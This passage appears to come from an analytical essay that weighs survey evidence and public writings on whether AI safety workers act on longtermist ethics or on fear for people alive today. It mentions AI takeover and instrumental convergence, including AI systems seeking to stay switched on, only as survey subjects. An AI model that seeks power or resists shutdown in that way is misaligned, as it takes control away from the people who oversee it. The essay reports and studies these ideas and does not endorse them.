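The summit question combined extinction with disempowerment, which many people could survive. One respondent put extinction alone below 10%. If only a fifth of the median estimate, or 5 percentage points, is the risk that AI kills everyone now alive, the expected toll among 8 billion people is 400 million deaths. A project that removed a thousandth of that risk would save 400,000 lives in expectation, fifty times the 8,000 saved by lowering the probability of extinction by one in a million. If bednets save a life for $4,000, the project would save present people more cheaply as long as it cost less than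 $1.6 billion. Starting from the lowest answer, 5%, the same steps give 80,000 lives and a limit of $320 million.

The dates also matter. Most of today's adults would have died before a catastrophe in the 2090s, but most people alive now can expect to live to 2033.

Some people in the field hold beliefs that would also give them a strong selfish reason to work on AI safety. A researcher who commented on the results put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%, and mostly agreed with a colleague's guess that a takeover would kill, on average, about half of the people alive at the time. Together, these estimates imply that each person has about a 17.5% chance of being killed, although the colleague did not specify how soon after a takeover the deaths would occur.

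Most of the summit's respondents could justify their work by the danger to people alive today, provided they think it has a real effect on the risk. But longtermists could give the same answers. Readers could infer a longtermist motive from the estimates only if someone devoted a career to AI safety while believing the risk was tiny or almost impossible to reduce. No respondent gave a tiny estimate, and the published questions did not cover how much difference respondents thought their work made.

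### Preventing catastrophe or improving the future

The organisers also asked whether the community should put more or fewer resources into various kinds of work, on a scale from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more").

| Area | What the work is for | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI-enabled human takeover | Stopping a person or group from using AI to seize lasting power | +0.78 |
| Better futures | Making the future as good as possible if humanity survives | +0.51 |
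| Misaligned AI takeover | Stopping AI systems from seizing power themselves | −0.14 |

Better futures work fits longtermism best, because most of its benefits would go to people who do not exist yet. Respondents wanted more of it, but on average they wanted slightly less work on misaligned AI, the threat most often associated with extinction. This could look like a preference for the far future over the present generation.

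However, respondents rated each area separately, so they never had to choose between preventing extinction and improving the future. The question was also about changes to current spending, so a person could consider misaligned AI the greatest danger and still think that other problems have received too little attention. One respondent said their answers mainly reflected neglect. The critic of the guest list suspected that some people had asked for more of everything while others had assumed a fixed budget, where every increase requires a cut.

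The average for misaligned AI also combines opposing views. Respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more on it, while those who expected AGI later leaned substantially towards spending less. Beliefs about timing can therefore explain much of the result without any difference in ethics.

Support for work on human takeover is equally hard to interpret, because a permanent dictatorship would oppress people alive today as well as their descendants. One respondent favoured this work partly because the threat was "potentially more legible to politicians and the public".

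When 58 respondents picked up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources, they favoured advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States. Only 15% picked technical safety research, which came tenth of 14. People who want more resources for persuading governments and companies have a practical reason to look for arguments that those audiences will accept, whatever first persuaded them personally.

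Respondents' comments on the word "disempowerment" give the best clues to what they value. One would not count a future as disempowerment if humans as they are today no longer existed but humans' considered preferences still had a major influence. Another said that permanent disempowerment might not make the future bad. A third made an exception for a successor species that humanity had deliberately put in charge and that kept many human values. Someone who cared only about people alive now would take little comfort from the survival of those people's values, unless those people had chosen the change themselves. These three respondents were therefore probably thinking at least partly about the long-term future. The organisers published only a selection of comments, so we cannot tell how common such thinking was.

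### How people came to longtermist work

In 2020, Open Philanthropy surveyed 217 people, most of them involved or interested in longtermist work, to find out which efforts to build the community had influenced them. It had invited 242 people and offered each $200 to complete a questionnaire that probably took around three hours. Rose (2021), in *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020*, grouped the respondents by the work they seemed likely to do, including technical AI research, AI policy, biosecurity and community building.

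The sample was longtermist by the funder's standards. "Longtermist priority work" meant any work that Open Philanthropy's longtermist staff considered a high priority, so someone who worked on AI solely to protect people alive today could have qualified. For jobs outside the main groups, Rose classified motives as longtermist or non-longtermist, but this was Rose's own assessment, and the published material includes no question about ethical beliefs to base it on.

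Respondents wrote a paragraph or two about their "origin story", the questionnaire's term for how they had come to this work. Rose used these accounts to work out where each person had first encountered effective altruism or related ideas. Personal contact was the most common route, at about 26%. Others came through the 80,000 Hours website, university classes, LessWrong, or *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, fan fiction that teaches habits of reasoning. The median age at first encounter was 20, and the median year was 2015.

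Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Peter Singer influenced respondents the most. Bostrom is a philosopher who argues that extinction would destroy an enormous amount of future value. Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, warns that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone. Singer is best known for arguing that people in rich countries should do much more for the global poor and for animals. Someone who had read all three would have seen arguments for helping present people, future people and other species. About 6% of respondents described discovering two of these intellectual circles separately, such as Bostrom's work and effective altruism. The real figure is probably higher, because nobody asked respondents about this.

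This is consistent with people having had mixed motives from the start, but how they entered the field doesn't show why they stay. A student who came to it through Singer may now be a longtermist, and a reader of Bostrom may have become frightened for her own family. The unpublished origin stories probably contain many explicit reasons, and a researcher with access could sort the stories by reason, as Rose sorted them by source.

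The survey also mostly missed people who had started towards longtermist work and turned away, and people who had found the ideas repellent, as Rose acknowledged. Most of the influences it recorded probably date from 2015 to 2018, before systems like ChatGPT, which anyone can try, could give people reason to fear AI.

### A question about the value of the future

In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on the long-term risks of AI at organisations including OpenAI, DeepMind and the Future of Humanity Institute. Forty-four people replied (Bensinger, 2021, *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*). He asked how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been", first because humanity had not done enough technical safety research, and then because AI systems had not done what the people deploying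 them intended. The median answers were 20% and 30%.

This wording defines catastrophe in terms of the whole future, so it covers a world in which everyone alive today lives happily into old age but humanity later achieves far less than it could have. It also sets no deadline, so the loss could come centuries after the respondents have died. The 20% is therefore not an estimate of the danger to people alive in 2021, and comparing it with the summit's 25% cannot show whether researchers have become more afraid.

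Some respondents noted that the question was broad. One who answered 20% to both parts said the phrase could describe either the destruction of the world or a future "far better than the present" that might have been better still, and tried to give an answer between the two. Another said that humanity might need advanced AI to reach the best possible futures, so the question could count never building it as a failure. A third said that the people deploying AI might have bad intentions, in which case the future could be better if their systems disobeyed them.

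None of the comments Bensinger quoted objected to using the value of the future as the measure, which suggests that this way of thinking was familiar in the field in 2021. But a person can answer a question as worded without sharing the values behind it, and only 38% of the people he contacted responded.

Bensinger had expected at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations to put the probability of loss from too little safety research above 10%. Of the 19 respondents who most closely matched that group, 11 (58%) did. The other eight were working on AI risk while putting the probability at 10% or less. Longtermism would help explain that choice, but so would a belief that their own work was unusually useful.

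### Moral values and patience among alignment researchers

AE Studio surveyed about 125 alignment researchers in 2024 alongside its survey of effective altruists, and recruited both groups through forum posts. The researchers included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, and 18% said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation.

Effective altruists and alignment researchers completed a questionnaire that scores moral values on three scales. "Traditionalism" covers respect for authority and custom, "compassion" covers empathy, fairness and care for the vulnerable, and "liberty" covers personal freedom and resistance to government control. Both groups scored low on traditionalism and high on compassion. Effective altruists scored significantly higher than alignment researchers on compassion and significantly lower on liberty.

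AE Studio inferred that effective altruists might be more receptive to work with plainly humanitarian results. The survey doesn't show that alignment researchers care less about people suffering now because they are thinking about the far future, since none of its scales measures concern for people according to when they live. Someone who enjoys the technical problem or wants to survive could equally have a lower compassion score. The two groups also differed in sex, age and politics, and any of these differences could account for part of the gap in compassion scores. Men outnumbered women by almost nine to one among alignment researchers and about two to one among effective altruists.

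AE Studio also measured patience with the Monetary Choice Questionnaire, in which people choose between a smaller sum of money now and a larger one later. Researchers summarise the choices with a discount rate, *k*, where a sum *A* that arrives after *D* days is worth *A* / (1 + *kD*) now. If *k* is 0.001, $100 in 100 days is worth about $91 now. Both groups had very low rates, which AE Studio thought made sense for "rationalist longtermist thinkers".

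But patience with one's own money over a few months is very different from giving moral weight to strangers in the distant future, and AE Studio's own results show that one is a poor guide to the other. The effective altruists it surveyed were also very patient, yet only about a quarter wanted longtermist causes to be the movement's primary focus.

AE Studio tailored its survey statements to each community and put the ones about longtermism to effective altruists, so the survey doesn't show how many alignment researchers are longtermists. It does show how long they had been involved. Only about 40% of the alignment researchers had been involved for two years or more, compared with 65% of the effective altruists. If, hypothetically, 80% of the longer-serving researchers and 40% of the newer ones were longtermists, the overall share would be 56%. The share could therefore have fallen by 24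 points in two years without anyone changing their mind. Motives in a field growing this fast can change mainly through recruitment, although the survey may overrepresent newcomers because it was shared through an open link on a forum.

### Reasons in people's own words

For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. The questions covered when human-level AI might arrive, how it could cause an existential catastrophe, what might prevent one, and what mistakes the AI safety community had made. McLean did not include a question about why the experts cared, and deliberately avoided the details of philosophical arguments.

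Most of the experts understood "existential catastrophe" in Toby Ord's sense, as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. When they described how it might happen, seven accepted some version of a scenario in which misaligned AI takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. Others talked about instability, extreme inequality and the collapse of human institutions, all of which would hurt people alive at the time. An expert could define the danger by humanity's potential and illustrate it with harm to people alive at the time, so these answers don't show which concern motivates them. Nobody from MIRI was available for an interview, which left a serious gap in the sample.

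Surveys of people entering the field mostly cover practical questions. According to *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, AI Safety Support, an organisation that helped people into AI safety careers, asked people in 2021 what information they lacked, what would help them, and why they did not work on AI safety. The introductory course AGI Safety Fundamentals asked participants about their next steps, and most of the 61 who answered planned to look for a job, internship or fellowship. These answers are useful to course organisers but do not show respondents' ethical views.

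Apart Research, which runs AI safety hackathons, ran a more promising survey that asked about 70 people for their attitudes to arguments about AI risk. A commenter on the same analysis described it as "basically, 'what converted you'" and offered to share anonymised results privately, but no public version appears to exist. Even the full results might concern beliefs more than values, because someone can be persuaded that AI systems will try to gain power, and that the danger is real, without indicating whose lives make it important to them.

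*Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety* has a similar limit. It draws on interviews with 22 effective altruists who doubted the risk from AGI. One of the two basic questions was whether general AI could plausibly lead to human extinction, and answering no doesn't rule out being a committed longtermist.

In 2023, Sanjay came much closer to asking for an ethical reason by inviting replies from people who rejected longtermism but feared AI. The fullest reply came from the person who put the risk of extinction at between 1% and 5% over 30 years. They saw extinction mainly as a harm to people and animals already alive. Creating a happy life seemed somewhat good to them, but they thought the risk of creating a miserable one roughly cancelled that out. They also wanted to work on problems that hurt the poor most, and were unwilling to spend their life on something that might prove useless. Only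 some of these reasons concern future people. The last, a dislike of long shots, also steers people away from longtermist causes in the EA Survey.

Another person favoured work on economic inequality, a near-termist cause, partly for a long-term reason. They saw it as protection against AI over the next 100 to 1,000 years. They thought profit-seeking companies would build the most powerful systems, and that a society that treated its own members better would be more likely to produce AI that treated humans well. A third called themselves a near-termist mostly because of their studies and skills, which bear on their choice of job rather than their ethical views.

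Another commenter thought that a reasonable number of people in longtermist social circles give less weight to future lives simply because they come later. Economists call this a pure discount rate. At 1% a year, and with a constant population, an infinite future counts for only as much as 100 undiscounted years, and the next century accounts for 63% of that total. Someone who discounted at this rate would give considerable weight to their grandchildren but almost none to people living in a thousand years. They could work with longtermists and use the same vocabulary, yet be motivated mainly by the next century.

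None of the 13 people who replied to Sanjay said they worked on AI safety solely for the sake of people alive today. One knew people who rejected longtermism and feared AI, but said most of them were extremely uncertain about what work would help. Because so few people replied, and longtermists were common on the forum, this is only weak evidence that such workers were rare in 2023.

The sources therefore differ in how much they can contribute on ethical reasons:

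| Source | What people answered | Evidence about ethical reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, 2020 | How they came to longtermist work | They could volunteer reasons, but the published analysis covers routes |
| Bensinger, 2021 | The chance of losing much of the future's value | A guess, from their acceptance of the measure |
| Sanjay, 2023 | Whether they feared AI while rejecting longtermism | Direct, but from a handful of volunteers |
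| McLean, 2023–24 | How AI could go wrong and what to do | A guess, from definitions and examples |
| AE Studio, 2024 | Personality, moral values and views on research | General values, without a link to the choice of work |
| Summit attendees, 2026 | Risk, dates and resources | A guess, helped by a few comments |

Only Sanjay asked about ethics directly, in a forum post. CEA staff polled 19 experts in 2023, but their questionnaire was about AI safety's connection with effective altruism.

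### AI experts outside the safety field

People who have never studied AI safety researchers' arguments can still share their concern about catastrophic risks. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, about two-thirds of whom were academics and only 9% AI safety researchers. Most of the people he contacted had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Of the respondents, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

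Far fewer knew the ideas behind AI safety. Field reports that only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that AI systems with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. This conflicts with his more detailed results, in which 63% had never heard of the idea or had only heard of it, and 37% knew at least a little. On either figure, most of the experts knew little or nothing about a basic argument for fearing advanced AI, yet more than three-quarters thought researchers should be concerned.

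Agreeing that researchers should be concerned does not commit an expert to much. In the same survey, 43% said that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, and 42% said AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about. "Catastrophic" also covers disasters far short of extinction, so an expert could agree with the statement because of cyberattacks or accidents, without having any view about later generations.

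On a five-point scale, safety researchers' average agreement that people overstate the risks was 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. But every average Field gives for safety researchers is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered these questions. Most had come through a single fellowship in Cambridge.

Field also found that the experts least familiar with AI safety concepts were the least concerned. He concluded that people who want to communicate the risks should begin by explaining the concepts. But concern could also lead to familiarity, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Only one in ten of the 1,090 people he emailed replied, and those with some interest in the subject may have been more likely to reply.

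One of Field's nine statements concerned ethics. Overall, 57% agreed that some AI systems, now or in the future, may have a welfare of their own that people should care about. Safety researchers agreed most strongly, averaging 4.29, compared with 3.29 for academics. None of the statements was about future generations of humans, so the survey can't show whether safety researchers also differ from other AI experts in how much weight they give the far future.

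## Public explanations of the same work

Anonymous surveys can't show whether people in the movement changed what they tell outsiders. Essays, recruitment pages and open letters are better evidence of that. However, their writers may be giving their own reasons, advising others on which reasons to give, or stating only what a group could agree on. The best-known arguments for leaving longtermism out of the case for AI safety date from early 2022, before ChatGPT was released or FTX collapsed, so neither event could have prompted them.

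### Nanda's motive and his pitch

In *Post 45*, Neel Nanda (2022) reported a motive and recommended a pitch. He worked full time on AI safety, had recently joined the AI company Anthropic, and did "not really identify as a longtermist". He was highly sceptical of total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's well-being, and had some sympathy for person-affecting views. He gave people alive now somewhat more weight than those in the near future, and much more than those in the distant future. He thought these disagreements with common views in the movement made almost no difference to what he should do.

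Nanda did not say that he had ever been a longtermist, so his essay is evidence of a present-generation motive but not of a move away from longtermism. He also distinguished the reasons that justified his work from the feelings that kept him doing it. He found it easier to draw motivation from intellectual satisfaction and from being around effective altruists, who made AI safety feel exciting and high-status. Few survey questions about ethics would detect these sources of motivation.

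Nanda's recommended pitch claims that AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction within his lifetime, and that pandemics and biological weapons have at least a 0.1% chance. (His own estimate for AI was probably 10–20%.) With 8 billion people alive, those minimum figures mean 80 million and 8 million expected deaths. He pointed out that both claims already sound strange to a newcomer, and that every further claim is another chance to lose the listener. He therefore wanted introductory courses to stop opening with the moral weight of future people.

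Nanda accepted that a person could agree with his argument and still reasonably put global poverty, factory farming or climate change first. Longtermism could change such a person's priorities, even if it is a poor argument to open with. He conceded that people recruited through his argument might never learn to compare causes, and could miss the next important problem.

Although Nanda rejected longtermism, he wrote three years later in *Neel Nanda's Quick takes* (2025) that he still identified as an effective altruist, at a time when others were distancing themselves from the movement.

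### Alexander's advice on presentation

The blogger Scott Alexander made a similar case in *Long termism vs existential risk*, posted on the movement's forum in April 2022. He recommended a different pitch and called longtermism an interesting philosophy, but did not say whether it was his own reason for worrying about AI.

Alexander cited a forecast that gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. On that timeline, he wrote, unaligned AI might kill "you and everyone you know", so there was little point in first persuading people to care about the year 30,000. He expected the simpler pitch to avoid the accusation that longtermists neglect people who are suffering now, and to direct objections to the question he thought mattered most, whether the danger is real. He meant this as advice for talking to non-philosophers, and thought philosophers whose actual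 motive was longtermism "should say so".

Alexander looked for cases where longtermism and concern for only the present generation would recommend different actions. In one example, a donor can either lift 1 billion people out of poverty for certain or remove a 1% chance of a nuclear war that kills 10 billion. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million lives to someone who counts only the present generation, while a longtermist would much prefer to prevent the war. Alexander thought real choices were rarely like this. A one-in-a-million chance of preventing the apocalypse is worth about 7,000 present lives, which the best charities could save for $30 million, and he expected $30 million spent on existential risk to achieve far more than that.

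His conclusion depends on risk reduction being cheap. If cutting the risk by one in a million costs $1 billion, as Lewis assumed, the two views imply different uses of the money.

Slow Boring's *What's long-term about "longtermism"?*, by a commentator outside the movement, similarly describes curbing existential risk as important "even without big philosophy ideas". The strict definition of "existential risk" already refers to the long-term future, but Nanda often used the term to mean extinction. He said he cared less than a longtermist would about the difference between killing almost everyone and killing everyone.

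### MacAskill's objection

William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, commented on *Long termism vs existential risk* that he would promote both ideas but leaned towards longtermism because it was closer to what he fundamentally believed. He worried about winning support for a means but not for the goal behind it. For example, people who eat less meat for their health may switch from beef to chicken, which does not help an advocate who wants fewer animals to suffer.

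He described three ways in which this could happen with AI:

- People might prevent extinction but let AI lock in bad values, which MacAskill thought would cost a large share of the future's expected value.
- People who care mainly about themselves and their contemporaries might decide that AI's benefits, perhaps including digital immortality, outweigh a small risk, and try to speed it up.
- AI progress might slow down, and recruits who had joined out of fear might lose interest instead of moving to the next most important longtermist project.

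MacAskill also doubted that longtermism was the harder idea to sell. He cited message tests by Rethink Priorities suggesting that the educated public reacted about equally well to longtermism and existential risk. When people rated how much governments should prepare for about ten risks, AI came last or close to last. The tests therefore gave communicators little reason to replace future generations with AI as the lead message. A commenter replied that anyone who will work on AI risk has to accept the arguments about AI anyway, so asking them to accept longtermism first can only make recruitment harder.

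In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill also chose to promote the claim that we should do much more to protect future generations and to leave out the stronger claim that protecting them should be the key moral priority. On the forum, he gave one reason based on conviction and one that was tactical: he was more confident of the weaker claim, and he thought it led to the same actions most of the time.

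### A case that governments can use

Shulman and Thornley's advice to rely on cost-benefit analysis applies only to arguments aimed at governments. American agencies already use the method. Their main example is a ten-year programme against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters, at a cost of less than $400 billion. Shulman and Thornley calculate its value in five steps:

1. The programme lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Such a catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion of fewer than 9 billion people, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 points.
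2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounting by 7% a year for ten years reduces it to $646 billion.
5. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, and their share is worth $517 billion.

The programme's benefits therefore exceed its cost even without counting foreigners or anyone not yet born. The first step is the least secure, because the figure of 0.1 percentage points is a judgment. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining many worlds that fit what we know about our own, and claiming that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. With the other figures unchanged, the programme would break even if it lowered the risk by about 0.077 percentage points. The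 threshold is lower for AI safety, since they allow at most $10 billion for it. That sum would be worth spending if it lowered the risk by one in 50,000.

Cost-benefit analysis gives little support to what Shulman and Thornley call "pure longtermist goods", such as refuges where a few survivors could rebuild civilisation, because these would save hardly anyone alive today. It also rules out other measures a longtermist might want if they cost more than they are worth to present people. Shulman and Thornley expect these omissions to matter little, because the most effective measures pass the test and make the remaining ones less useful. For example, if two safeguards each halve a 1% risk, the first lowers it by 0.5 percentage points and the second by only 0.25.

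They would let governments build refuges if citizens were willing to pay for them out of moral concern. An average of $5 from each American would raise $1.65 billion a year. Longtermists could try to increase citizens' willingness to pay by arguing openly for their views.

Shulman and Thornley also consider whether longtermists should defend this policy in public while lobbying privately for more. They reject the idea, partly because they respect other citizens' preferences and partly because people who suspected longtermists of doing this would have good reason to keep them away from power. Their advice therefore limits what longtermists ask of governments as well as how they argue for it, but it doesn't require them to give up longtermism.

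### What recruits read

In 2022, prominent organisations still advertised their concern for the far future. Alexander's examples included the Long-Term Future Fund and the FTX Future Fund, which described its purpose as supporting "ambitious projects to improve humanity's long-term prospects".

In a career review published in 2026, 80,000 Hours recommends fieldbuilding, which means recruiting and training people for AI safety, as a way "to reduce catastrophic risk from advanced AI". It argues that skilled people are scarce and that one person can influence many careers, and it does not appeal to future generations. The trait it values most in a fieldbuilder is sincere dedication to AI safety, which a longtermist and someone afraid for their own children could both have.

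This contrast is weaker evidence of change than it looks. The slogans of 2022 came from funders, and 80,000 Hours wrote its review for people already considering a job in AI safety, who may not have needed an argument about ethics. Comparing archived versions of its introductory page on AI risk would better show whether the reasons changed, because the organisation, subject and audience would be roughly the same.

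Mollie Gleiberman (2023) notes in *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’* that AI and existential risk had consistently topped 80,000 Hours' list of the world's most pressing problems since 2016. The organization had therefore made AI a priority before any later change in how it explained its work on AI.

Recruitment material can also change who works in the field. 80,000 Hours reports that the field grew from a few dozen full-time workers in 2017 to over a thousand in 2025. It cites a survey by the funder Coefficient Giving of several hundred people in AI safety, more than 60% of whom named a particular fieldbuilding project as one of the most important influences on their choice of path. If such projects stop relying on longtermism, they will attract more people who don't accept it, so a change in how the work is presented could also change the workforce's motives.

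### The 2026 letter from AI company employees

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,224 by the next day, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026).

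The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They hoped that AI could create a much better future, and warned that AI companies might be close to automating their own research. Willison summarises their worry as faster progress combined with intense competition. The signers wrote that society might need "the option to buy time" to deal with emerging risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight (quoted in Reece, 2026).

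People with different ethical views could accept all of this. A longtermist might picture the "dramatically better future" lasting for millions of years, while a parent might think of the next twenty. An engineer who expected no catastrophe could still want better security. The request was also modest. According to Fortune, the signers wanted the means to slow AI down if that became necessary, so someone who expected never to need them could still sign as a precaution.

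A joint letter has to be acceptable to everyone who signs it, so its drafters have reason to leave out anything that would divide the signers. The drafters could have published the same text if 400 of the first 1,134 signers had been thinking of future generations, 400 of their own survival and the rest of reckless competitors. The letter is good evidence of which reasons employees of rival companies were willing to give together in public, but it can't show which reason mattered most to any of them. Struckman and Kupiec's interviews about the 2023 pause letter show how far a signer's view can be from the text.

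Supporters also give their own reasons. Thezvi, who endorsed the letter, wrote that it raised his hope that "we will manage to not die", a much blunter phrase than the signers' language about emerging risks.

### The charge of strategic ambiguity

Gleiberman, a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, accuses the movement of telling outsiders and insiders different things from the beginning. New recruits and the general public heard about global poverty, while committed members discussed AI and existential risk. Vague phrases such as "doing good" covered both, and the good reputation of the poverty work helped draw some recruits towards AI and existential risk. Gleiberman bases this on 4,836 texts and four years of observing the movement online.

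Her complaint is that newcomers hear about malaria nets when insiders' priority is AI. Nanda and Alexander proposed a somewhat different change. They wanted newcomers to hear about AI straight away, which would narrow that gap but could open another between insiders' actual reasons and the reasons they give.

Good evidence supports the difference in emphasis. Gleiberman quotes MacAskill writing in 2012 that new members tended to start with poverty or animal suffering and were often later convinced by arguments about existential risk. She also quotes leaders who admitted that the public, and even many supporters, wrongly thought the movement was only about donating to proven poverty charities. In his reply to Alexander, MacAskill said that he and most people working on existential risk thought the large majority of that risk came from AI, although AI takeover was only a small part of his book.

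The evidence that anyone concealed these priorities is much weaker. MacAskill made that remark on a public forum, and Gleiberman used only public material, without creating a forum account. She describes the AI agenda as "hidden in plain sight". The community's surveys were also public, including the leaders' preference for long-term causes in 2019 and the divided answers on longtermism.

EA Survey respondents rated global poverty highest until 2020, so it was not just a front. Some of the two-level message that Gleiberman found may simply reflect different priorities among more and less engaged members.

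However, publishing a survey on a specialist forum does little to inform someone who has only read a popular book about charity. Leaders who knew that newcomers misunderstood the movement could have corrected them sooner and more prominently. Gleiberman's evidence supports that criticism better than a charge of secrecy. Her method is also poorly suited to finding hidden motives, because she reads only what people chose to post. She avoided interviews because she expected members to be less candid with a researcher than with each other.

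In 2023, most leaders wanted AI safety outreach to leave out the movement's ideas. People who hold this view can reply that choosing a reason the audience shares is not deception if the speaker accepts it too. For example, a longtermist who tells a legislator that AI could kill her constituents believes what he is saying. If that danger is enough to justify the safety tests he wants, she can judge the proposal properly without hearing about the distant future. But he would deceive her if he denied being a longtermist when she asked.

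The reply fails when the shared reason doesn't support the request. Suppose advanced AI would eventually prevent 6 million deaths a year, so that each year of delay would mean 6 million more deaths. Someone who counts only the 8 billion people alive today would accept a one-year pause if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points. A longtermist who expects 10<sup>14</sup> future lives would accept the same pause for a reduction of about one in 17 million. If the true reduction were between those figures, a longtermist who defended the pause as protecting people alive today would be asking them to accept a policy expected to cause more deaths among them than it prevented.
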